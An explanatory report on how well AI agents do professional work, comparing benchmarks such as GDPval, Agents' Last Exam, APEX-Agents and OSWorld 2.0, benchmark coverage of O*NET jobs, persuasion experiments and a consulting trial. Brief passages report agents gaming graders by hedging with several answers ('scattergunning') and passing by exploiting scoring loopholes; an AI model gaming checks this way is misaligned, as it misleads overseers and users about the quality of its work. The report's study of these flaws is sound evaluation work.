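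The researchers call these figures an upper bound because spending on computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But the study includes no model newer than August 2025. The odds of matching a professional rose about sixfold on GDPval between the original paper and GPT-5.5, and about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index between October 2025 and July 2026. Under the MIT trend, the odds rise only about 1.4-fold a year. Changes in setup probably explain some of that difference, but if much of it is real progress, the forecast could be too low.

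### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Freelancers sold past projects | GPT-5 wrote them from O*NET |
| Output | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Up to 700 words of text |
| Standard for success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a professional's work, and acceptable to a client | Usable without edits |
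| AI's setup | Web search and code tools, or a chat website | Full desktop, long time limit and a critic | One written reply |
| Latest result | 84.9% | 15.8% | Over 70% on tasks of about 1.5 hours |

The best evidence on how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ comes from models tested on both. GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Index, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Index also requires that a client would accept the work, which may lower its scores somewhat but seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

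The kind of output seems to matter most. Language models have been trained more on text and code than on 3D models and video, and their early successes on the Index included reports, charts made with code, and images from a generator. Small blemishes also matter less in a spreadsheet than in an animation. The evidence for this explanation is so far mainly descriptions of what passed and failed, and a breakdown of scores by type of project would test it.

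The standard for success matters more for the MIT study. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to better than an average worker cut the success rate from 60% to 27% on the same answers. Similarly, in GDPval, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable by the estimate above, but only 39% was at least as good as the expert's. The MIT study's 70% therefore doesn't show better performance than GPT-5's 39%.

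All three studies give the AI the information it needs, which probably makes it score higher than it would in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their usual length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and corporate law that mixes irrelevant files with the useful ones. The top score in February was 30%, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. However, the test's designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the irrelevant files aren't the only possible reason for the low score.

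Differences in elicitation can't explain why scores were higher in some studies than in others. By July 2026 the Remote Labor Index had the most generous setup but the lowest scores, while the MIT study allowed each model only one reply and found much higher success rates. A better setup could raise scores on the Index's freelance projects further, especially if agents learn to use graphical software well.

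### What a high score would mean for a working day

Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these tests to lead to more delegation rather than the automation of whole professions. They compare the tests to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems that covers a narrow part of a programmer's job. AI's progress on that part has changed the job without ending it, and programmers now write less code themselves and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. To show that AI could replace people, a test would need to include longer stretches of work in the messy setting of a real business.

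GDPval's own figures suggest how much checking this could involve. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the AI for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the job herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the time the AI takes, *R* is the time she spends on the review, *H* is the time she would need to do the job, and *w* is the chance that the AI's work is good enough. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109, *H* is 404 and *w* is 0.39, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 finishes its part 90 times as fast as she would, but she gets the work done only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose work was good enough 12.5% of the time, she would have been better off without it.

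If *w* rose to GPT-5.5's 84.9% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, making her 2.3 times as fast as working alone. She would spend more than 60% of that time on the review. The formula is slightly biased against the AI, because it includes time for checking the AI's work but not for checking a colleague's, and because she would probably get faster with practice. It also leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. If she skipped the review, she would save most of the remaining time, but roughly one in fifty pieces of GPT-5's work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong.

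## Long professional tasks scored by fixed checks

Human judges are slow and often disagree, as the GDPval comparisons showed. Other researchers list what a correct result must contain before the test, then have software check the agent's work against that list. This makes it practical to rerun a long test on every new model. However, the score only measures whether the work satisfies the list, and a client might still dislike work that does.

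Some checklists consist of exact checks, such as whether a total is right or a file opens. Others are rubrics, sets of yes-or-no criteria that a language model usually applies. With either kind, testers can report both the full pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the system meets every requirement, and the mean score, which gives partial credit.

On long tasks, the share of requirements an agent meets can be much higher than the share of tasks it passes, because long tasks tend to have more requirements. If an agent meets each of *n* requirements independently with probability *q*, it passes the whole task with probability *q*ⁿ.

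| Chance of meeting each requirement | Task with 4 requirements | Task with 27 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 6% |
| 95% | 81% | 25% |
| 99% | 96% | 76% |

An agent that gets 95% of the details right could therefore score 81% or 25%, depending on how many details the test checks. Failing the whole task for one mistake is fair when the mistake ruins the work, as a wrong bank account number ruins a payment, but harsh when a reviewer could fix it in a minute.

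### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues released from the University of California, Berkeley, in June 2026, is the broadest of these tests. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, from animation to brain imaging. More than 250 experts helped build it by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the input files and software installed, and has no access to the reference answer.

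Sun and colleagues chose tasks whose results could be checked. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because nobody could say objectively whether the agent had succeeded. They would accept a request to rebuild a particular existing game, since a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare what happens. Where a task needs a language model to judge an image or video, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion.

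Many tasks also have a gate, a condition the work must meet to earn any credit. In a task that involves programming a cutting machine, for example, the agent scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

The published scores come from the only tasks that are public, about 150 of them. Sun and colleagues sorted these into three overlapping tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that agents could already partly do, Full-Spectrum has 55 that together cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The table gives the June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and later results for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The later results come from *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test.

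| Tier | GPT-5.5: full pass rate | GPT-5.5: mean score | Opus 5.5: full pass rate | Opus 5.5: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7 | 53.7% | 83.9 |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0 | 32.7% | 58.4 |
| Last-Exam | 0% | 11.2 | 15.8% | 33.9 |

The gap between GPT-5.5's pass rate and its mean score shows how much credit its failed attempts earned. On the Near-Term tier, 38.1% of attempts passed, contributing 38.1 points to the mean score of 64.7. The other 26.6 points came from the 61.9% that failed, so the average failed attempt earned about 43% of the credit. That average fell to 17% on Full-Spectrum and 11% on Last-Exam. When GPT-5.5 failed, its work was often partly finished on the easier tasks but usually far from finished on the hardest.

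Partial credit is still a poor measure of how useful failed work is. An agent that did nearly everything right but failed a gate gets zero, even if an expert could have fixed its work quickly. Another agent might earn 80% for a financial model in which one wrong formula near the top makes all the figures below it useless. To measure how useful the failed work is, researchers would have to time experts finishing it.

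The hardest tier has only 38 tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by 2.6 points. The archived leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 2.6% on that tier instead of 0%, and at 44% instead of 38.1% on Near-Term. Opus 5.5's 15.8% is six tasks, too many to attribute to a lucky run.

Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model accounts for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the choice between well-made harnesses. The results compare agents only with one another, though. An expert finished each project at least once, but that doesn't show how often a second expert would meet every requirement. Some professionals would surely fail too, perhaps over a rounding convention or a file format.

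### Why agents failed the exam

Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. About three-quarters were failures of understanding or approach, and they conclude that agents lack specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. Without that knowledge, the agents improvised scripts where an expert would have used the usual software. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents seldom used it.

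The agents may also have written scripts because their training had made them better at scripts. The main harnesses began as tools for typing commands and writing code, and the researchers added screen control for this test. Even an agent that knew exactly which program an architect would use might still write a script. Comparing the same agent with and without an expert's written instructions would help separate the two explanations.

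Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55% to 85% partial credit, and lowest in education, below 25%. Business and legal tasks were in between, at 50% to 55%. But some fields have very few tasks. The current public version has two legal tasks out of 122, and one is to calculate fees from a billing register, so it provides very little evidence about lawyers' work.

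### The current leaderboard

By late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led the newer version of the exam with a full pass rate of 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. A few days earlier, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* had listed Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, with a mean score of 77.4%.

The top three scores are closer than the ranking makes them look. On 122 tasks, 47.5% and 46.7% differ by one pass, 58 against 57. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so Fable 5.2's figure fits 53 passes out of 113. Its rate on all 122 tasks would be between 43% and 51%, depending on how it would have done on those nine.

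OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on the exam at 5% of the cost. That lead is in partial credit. On full passes, the leaderboard shows the two models 0.6 points apart. The cost difference matters to anyone using the agent's work. The partial-credit gap may matter to someone who plans to correct that work, but the full-pass gap is the relevant one for someone who wants to use it as is.

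The task set changed between June and November, so the rise in overall success from 24.0% to 47.5% doesn't show that success doubled. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the old set and 42.6% of the new one, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and 43.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 30% of both. On the archived leaderboard, which gives a fairer comparison, the best pass rate rose from 26.6% for GPT-5.5 to 38.2% for Opus 5.5. Some of that rise could still come from training on the public tasks, which are available to every developer.

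The attempts are cheap, not counting the cost of checking them. Opus 5.5's run on the 147 tasks of the old set cost an estimated $1,340, or about $9 per task and $24 for each task it fully passed.

### APEX-Agents and the problem of hedged answers

APEX-Agents covers fewer jobs in more depth, with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its developer, Mercor, sells expert-written data for training AI. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says that professionals spent 5 to 10 days building each "world", a project with its own documents, and then wrote tasks that use the files. In the current version, a world has an average of 167 files, along with email, chat and a calendar, according to *APEX-Agents 1.1*. The agent can't search the web. It has to meet an average of only four criteria per task, and a language model judges whether it has met them.

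When *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in January, the best agent used Gemini 3 Flash and fully passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. By September, the best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, passed 68.6%.

Part of that rise came from changes Mercor made to the test after finding a serious flaw in July. The rubric checked only whether the right answer appeared in the agent's work, so agents could score higher by giving several answers. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". For example, an agent could value a company using both the mean and the median of its rivals' prices and leave the client to choose, even though making that choice is part of a banker's job.

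The revised test has 240 tasks instead of 480, and a new judge that scores hedged answers as zero. Experts also checked that every task has one right answer, which the agent can find by reading the project's messages and documents. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The new judge wrongly fails more criteria than the old one (8.0% compared with 5.3%).

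Searching for the missing information made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15%, even though the instructions mentioned that they might contain useful context. Kimi K3's pass rate was almost 30 percentage points higher when it did search. These failures look more like bad habits than missing abilities, which suggests that developers could fix many of them quickly.

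Bennett and colleagues also ran each task four times. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts, the best result for consistency. If it had the same 68.6% chance of passing every task, it would pass only 22% of them on all four attempts. The much higher figure means that Astra can do some tasks reliably and not others, which helps an employer who can learn to tell them apart.

Later scores are harder to interpret. In November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% in *APEX Benchmarks* without saying whether this was a full pass rate or a mean score. Mercor reports both, and before the September revision it ranked agents by the mean. Artificial Analysis counts only full passes in its own version, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where the best result is 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max.

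Scores are much lower on Harvey LAB, a different legal test on Mercor's site. Attorneys wrote its 1,749 tasks, which require finished memos, contracts with marked changes and court filings in 24 practice areas. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.4%, which counts full passes on a single attempt, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. Corporate law had been one of the stronger areas on APEX-Agents, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% in early September. Most APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer and only 14% require a file, so the difference may come from having to produce a complete legal document that satisfies every criterion.

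### Computer use in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs for long stretches. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and asking the user about an inconsistency. While it works, a new email changes what it should do.

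Software scores the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 met every checkpoint on 20.6% of tasks, and its mean score was 54.8%. Its failed attempts therefore earned about 43% of the credit on average, as did GPT-5.5's on the Near-Term tier of Agents' Last Exam. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a version of the original test, so success on two-minute tasks was a poor predictor of success on long ones. By November, Opus 5 had reached 44.3% on the new tasks, according to Snorkel AI.

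These successes were concentrated in some tasks. If Opus 4.8 had met each checkpoint independently 54.8% of the time, it would have completed a 27-checkpoint task about once in 11 million attempts. It completed one in five tasks because it got some almost entirely right and others mostly wrong. When an agent's mistakes cluster like this, the formula *q*ⁿ overstates how quickly the pass rate falls as requirements are added.

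*OSWORLD 2.0* explains agents' failures differently from Agents' Last Exam. It reports that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the whole task. They dropped constraints, overlooked messages that arrived mid-task and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. The two findings are compatible because filing expenses takes little specialist knowledge, whereas setting up a simulation of molten plastic takes a lot. To replace a whole worker, an agent would have to overcome both weaknesses.

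Fixed checks have loopholes too. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the software checks only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route. The researchers searched for such loopholes by hand and had coding agents attack the tests. They also looked for checks so rigid that they failed good work over harmless formatting.

### Tests built to be hard

The designers wanted these tests to stay useful as models improved, so they looked for tasks that models couldn't yet do. A pass rate of 20% or 47% therefore doesn't estimate how often AI would succeed at a typical office task.

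The Last-Exam tier contains the tasks on which most agents scored zero, so its low pass rates in June largely resulted from how Sun and colleagues chose it. Brand and Burnham noted that APEX-Agents' designers also deliberately made their tasks hard for models. OSWorld 2.0's tasks focus on difficulties such as hidden information and changing instructions, which occur in some real assignments but not all. The test's own staff wrote about 90% of these tasks, learning the fields from tutorials and by experimenting with the software.

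Suppose 80% of an office's assignments are routine and 20% are difficult, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the routine ones and 20% of the difficult ones. It completes 76% of all assignments but would score only 20% on a test made from the difficult ones, so the test would understate how much of the office's work it can do. Conversely, if all the responsibility in the job lies in the difficult work, the 76% figure makes the agent look much closer to replacing the worker than it is.

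The Full-Spectrum tier comes closest to a fair sample, because Sun and colleagues chose it to cover all 55 fields. But it contains only one task for most fields and gives a rare specialty the same weight as a common one. Requiring checkable results also favors the AI. Developers can train agents automatically on work that software can check, so agents may be better at that work than at work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

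### Measuring difficulty by human time

METR's time horizon avoids one of these problems by rating each task's difficulty instead of reporting a pass rate for the whole set. METR times skilled people on a task, or estimates how long they would need, and then has an agent attempt the same task. It fits a curve to the agent's results on many tasks of different lengths. The curve has the same form as the MIT team's for written tasks, and its slope β measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted odds of success are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

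A 50% horizon of ten hours means that the agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. It is often misread as meaning that the agent can work alone for ten hours, but the agent may finish much sooner. Because the agent fails the other half of these tasks, the 80% horizon is a better guide for anyone who has to rely on the work. How far apart the two horizons are depends entirely on the slope β.

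| Slope β | 80% horizon when the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|
| −2 | About 2 hours |
| −1.08, the MIT team's estimate from METR's data | About 31 minutes |
| −0.27, the same team's estimate for written tasks | About a quarter of a second |

The absurd result in the last row shows that the 50% horizon stops working as a measure when the slope is nearly flat. At that slope, the MIT study's success rate of about 70% on tasks of an hour and a half implies a horizon of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, for models that could write only 700 words.

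The measure also has an upper limit. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Once an agent succeeds at most of the longest ones, the data no longer show where its success rate falls to 50%, and any horizon beyond that range is a guess about untested tasks. Because there are so few long tasks, how testers treat doubtful runs also matters more. If an agent passes by exploiting a fault in the scoring, testers must count the run as a success, count it as a failure or drop it, and each choice gives a different curve.

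### Whether horizons carry across fields

METR's tasks come from software and research, so its horizons may not apply to other work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons from existing tests in several other fields. Horizons on computer-use tests, including the original OSWorld, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, though growing at similar rates. Progress in self-driving was slower. METR cautioned that many individual estimates were noisy, and all of them predate the current models. Even so, the difference is large enough that no single horizon could describe what an AI system could do at the time.

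OSWorld 2.0 gives mixed support to the idea that length makes tasks hard. Full completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks, as METR's curve predicts, but mean scores on those tasks stayed high. The scoring rule may explain some of the fall, since longer tasks give an agent more chances to miss a requirement. Agents also failed many tasks that people found easy, and the time those tasks take people can't explain these failures.

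On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer, so a meaningful time horizon cannot be fitted to the results. The type of work probably mattered more than length. An effect of length could also have gone undetected, because there were few successes to compare and freelancers reported the lengths themselves. A client who wants to know whether AI could handle a project would learn more from AI's record on similar projects than from the project's length.

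## How much human work the tests cover

A client who looks for AI's record on similar projects will often find that nobody has tested anything similar. Two groups have measured how much human work existing tests cover by matching them to O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. Their headline figures range from 85% to about 10%, mostly because the groups count different things.

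### Matching tests to jobs

Test designers and economists describe the same work in different words. A programming test might ask for a "bubble sort", a simple way of putting a list in order, while O*NET has an entry for writing and maintaining computer programs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to translate between the two vocabularies. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks five tasks at a time until new batches added almost no new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks to classify.

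GPT-5 compared each of these test tasks with two lists based on O*NET and picked every entry that fit, so one test task could count toward several. The domain list divides 23 job families, such as legal work, into occupations and tasks. The skill list covers activities found in many jobs, such as getting information, and has 41 entries at its most detailed level. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Most disagreements were over vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to either media or computing.

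### What the coverage figures count

Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. An entry counts as covered if at least one test task matches it, so a job family with one matching task counts as much as computing, which has thousands. The figures don't measure the share of workers or working hours covered.

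These figures are easy to overstate. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports the first figure as 56.5% of "work activities", which makes the tests sound far more complete than they are. The study's own website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, warns that some test tasks look like real work but require little knowledge of the field.

The skill figure is higher partly because one task usually involves several activities. O*NET's activities also rarely specify whether the work is physical, so a test on a computer can cover an activity that most workers do with their hands.

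GDPval covers 11 job families, more than any other single benchmark. Wang and colleagues found only five in the Remote Labor Index, but they could classify just nine of its 240 projects because the rest are private.

### Why programming dominates

The DeepLearning.AI summary gives counts for three large job families.

| Job family | US workers | Total annual pay | Matching test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
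| Computing and mathematics | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 8,622 |
| Office and administrative support | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 3,186 |
| Management | 11 million | $1,326 billion | 676 |

On these counts, computing has about 27 times as many test examples per worker as management. The true imbalance may be larger, because the paper puts management at 1.4% of 19,179 matched examples, or about 270, rather than the 676 used here. Neither source explains the difference.

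The paper also puts computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, which looks too high. 5.2 million workers would be 7.6% of a workforce of only 68 million, and the United States has more than 150 million workers. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* cites the same study for a figure of 3.5%, which fits the headcount much better. Under either figure, the tests concentrate on a small part of the labor market. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and software can check the answers.

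Some neglected fields look well suited to AI. The study classifies 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital, though legal work has only 0.3% of the examples. However, a language model assigned these labels, and it had to call every task either digital or physical, even when a task is not clearly either, such as settling a dispute between two employees. The 88% therefore doesn't show what share of a manager's work an agent could do from a computer. It also counts tasks without regard to how long they take.

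The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They focus on getting information and working with computers, which together make up about 5.5% of employment when the researchers weight each activity by its importance in each job. Most jobs involve interacting with other people, but the benchmarks test this very little.

### A stricter count

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, counts an O*NET task as covered only if at least five prompts from a set of 29 benchmarks match it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have even one covered task, and 6 of the paper's 22 job families have none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

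| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 43 | 29 |
| What they count | Job families and general activities | Individual tasks within occupations |
| Matches needed | One | Five |
| Coverage | 56.5% of families, 85.4% of activities | 4.9% of tasks, about 10% of working hours |

The two results are compatible because the first method would count the whole legal family as covered on the basis of a few contract-drafting prompts. Mercor finds that the benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI as lawyers' work.

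The 10% is probably too low even by Mercor's own rule. The company left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, and it limited the number from each job family so that software would not dominate. It acknowledges that any incomplete list lowers the estimate, and it calls the results provisional. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because it could sell products to fill them. According to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*, it supplies AI developers with training data, evaluations and simulated workplaces in which agents can practice.

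The estimate of working hours is less solid than the count of tasks because O*NET reports how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Mercor relies on the method in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), which uses a language model to estimate task times. When the researchers combined single-task time estimates with O*NET's frequencies, they got more hours than people actually work. They instead had a model judge which task takes longer in every pair of tasks within an occupation, then solved for times that fit those rankings, the frequencies and the length of an average working day.

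Ranking tasks by how long they take leaves a lot of room for error in estimating the hours spent on each. If a worker does two tasks once each in an eight-hour day, the longer one could take anywhere from just over four hours to nearly eight. Ranking more tasks narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't replace a survey of how people spend their time.

O*NET is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* describes a Stanford working paper, also from October 2026, in which interviews with workers in six occupations identified 79 tasks missing from the database. Unless the tests include those tasks, they cover less of these occupations than either map implies.

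### What untested work allows

Suppose the tests cover 10% of all work and AI succeeds on 80% of the work they cover. The tests then show success on 8% of all work and failure on 2%. Nobody knows about the other 90%. AI might fail at all of it, leaving the true share at 8%, or succeed at all of it, which would bring the share to 98%. In general, if tests cover a share *c* of work and AI succeeds on a share *s* of that, the true share lies between

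$$cs \quad \text{and} \quad cs + (1 - c)$$

| Work covered | Success on covered work | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 82% |

The width of the range is always 1 − *c*, so higher scores on the same tests don't narrow it. Even these bounds assume that success on a test means success on the job.

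The tests' small coverage matters because designers don't choose tasks at random. A random sample of 400 tasks from all work, with a success rate of 80%, would have a usual margin of error of about 4 percentage points, even though 400 tasks are a tiny part of the economy. As with the long professional tests, designers often favor tasks that are hard for models, which lowers scores, and that software can check, which raises them. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

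Another approach is to have AI write the missing tests. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* first searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work requests and found enough to test only 143 of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. It then had a language model play workers in each occupation and generate requests for all 2,087 activities. The paper estimates that its test questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

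The researchers tried the generated questions on 20 activities that the real conversations covered and 20 that they didn't. Models ranked in much the same order on both sets, with an average correlation of 0.86. This is some evidence that the best model on tested work will also be among the best on untested work. But a language model scored each answer by comparing it with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. There were no human answers to compare, so the results can't show whether any model matches a person at these activities, and they don't narrow the range from 8% to 98%.

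### Persuasion in text

Direct experiments can cover some of the abilities that these benchmarks neglect. Persuasion, for example, is part of selling, managing and practicing law. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against strong human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The next table gives the average shift in agreement relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

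| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

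In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were wrong.

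AI's speed is a real advantage in a campaign conducted by text. It would help much less on the phone or at the door, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second, so AI's lead there could be much smaller. Canvassers normally work in person, but in the experiments they couldn't use their tone of voice or facial expressions.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a second decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on it. The fading hardly matters for a one-time donation or a vote the next day, but it matters a great deal for a manager who needs a team to stay committed to a plan.

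### Forecasting, management and teamwork

None of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied tests judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the chance of an event without a reliable formula. This is one of the easier kinds of judgment to test. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorized the answers. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. But these questions come with clear wording and a deadline, whereas a manager first has to work out which question matters.

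There is little evidence on management itself. In Mercor's map, 21 of 56 management occupations have at least one covered task, but that task may not involve managing anyone. O*NET's tasks for lawyers include both drafting contracts and supervising legal assistants, and five drafting prompts are enough for the occupation to count as covered. A manager's success also depends on what other people do over months, which is hard to measure with a test that has a fixed answer.

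Wang and colleagues used records of agents' attempts at the benchmarks to compare success rates across skills. They found that agents did best at self-contained work and had more trouble coordinating with people or finding information. The records came from different agents on different benchmarks, so part of the gap may reflect which agents took which tests.

The choice of model may also matter more for this kind of work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, models differed most on instructing or advising, and least on checking things and keeping records. The single activity with the largest difference was giving technical guidance to colleagues. Still, the test graded written replies to single requests, and giving good advice in one message is only a small part of working in a team.

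### Physical work

Tests of physical work are even harder to match to jobs. Wang and colleagues reviewed the existing robotics benchmarks and included only two. Many of the others test basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which are much smaller than the tasks listed in O*NET. Others show the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it in words. Even benchmarks with written instructions tend to use simple ones, such as picking up trash, so a good score would be little evidence that a robot could replace a plumber.

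Whether a test can reasonably leave out physical work depends on the question. Physical work is irrelevant to a company deciding whether to give an agent its bookkeeping. Comparisons between language models can leave it out because the models have no bodies, and so can a study of remote work, as long as its conclusions are about remote work.

Leaving out physical tasks is misleading when the claim is about human work in general. A system that matched people at every desk job still couldn't care for a patient or repair a roof, so its developers couldn't fairly say it did everything people do. Forecasts of job losses also need to account for physical tasks, because many jobs mix them with desk work. If AI writes a nurse's notes, for example, the nurse still has to turn patients and change dressings.

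Including physical work can also narrow the bounds without new tests. If physical tasks took up 40% of working hours and AI could do none of them, the range in the earlier example would shrink from 8–98% to 8–58%. Both assumptions are illustrative, and the second is too strict because robots already do some physical work.

Which test results matter for catastrophic risk depends on how the harm would happen. An AI system that can't lift a box could still carry out a cyberattack, so poor results in robotics are no reason to worry less about cyberattacks. They matter more in scenarios where AI has to build or maintain equipment without human help.

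## Evidence from workplaces and the labor market

Benchmarks leave out most human work, but people already use AI for much of it, and researchers can study the results. Unlike benchmarks, which score an AI system working alone, workplace studies usually measure a person working with AI, who may correct its bad work or fail to notice it.

### Trials with and without AI

The most trustworthy workplace studies are randomized trials, which give a randomly chosen group of workers access to AI. If workers chose for themselves, the most productive ones might be more likely to use AI, and researchers would mistake their higher output for an effect of AI.

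*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes the best-known early trial. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting it. About half of them were assigned 18 small product-development tasks. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Their work was also better, with an average quality score of 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 but no lesson, compared with 4.38 for those without AI.

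The other half worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and wrote more coherent answers, but more of their answers were wrong. A manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have favored the least accurate group. The lesson didn't help and may have done harm. Of the consultants who took it, 60% answered correctly, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 without it, although with about 120 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

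This result comes from one task, picked to make the model fail, so it doesn't show how often consultants run into such tasks. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The trial still shows that skilled people working in their own field couldn't tell when to distrust the AI.

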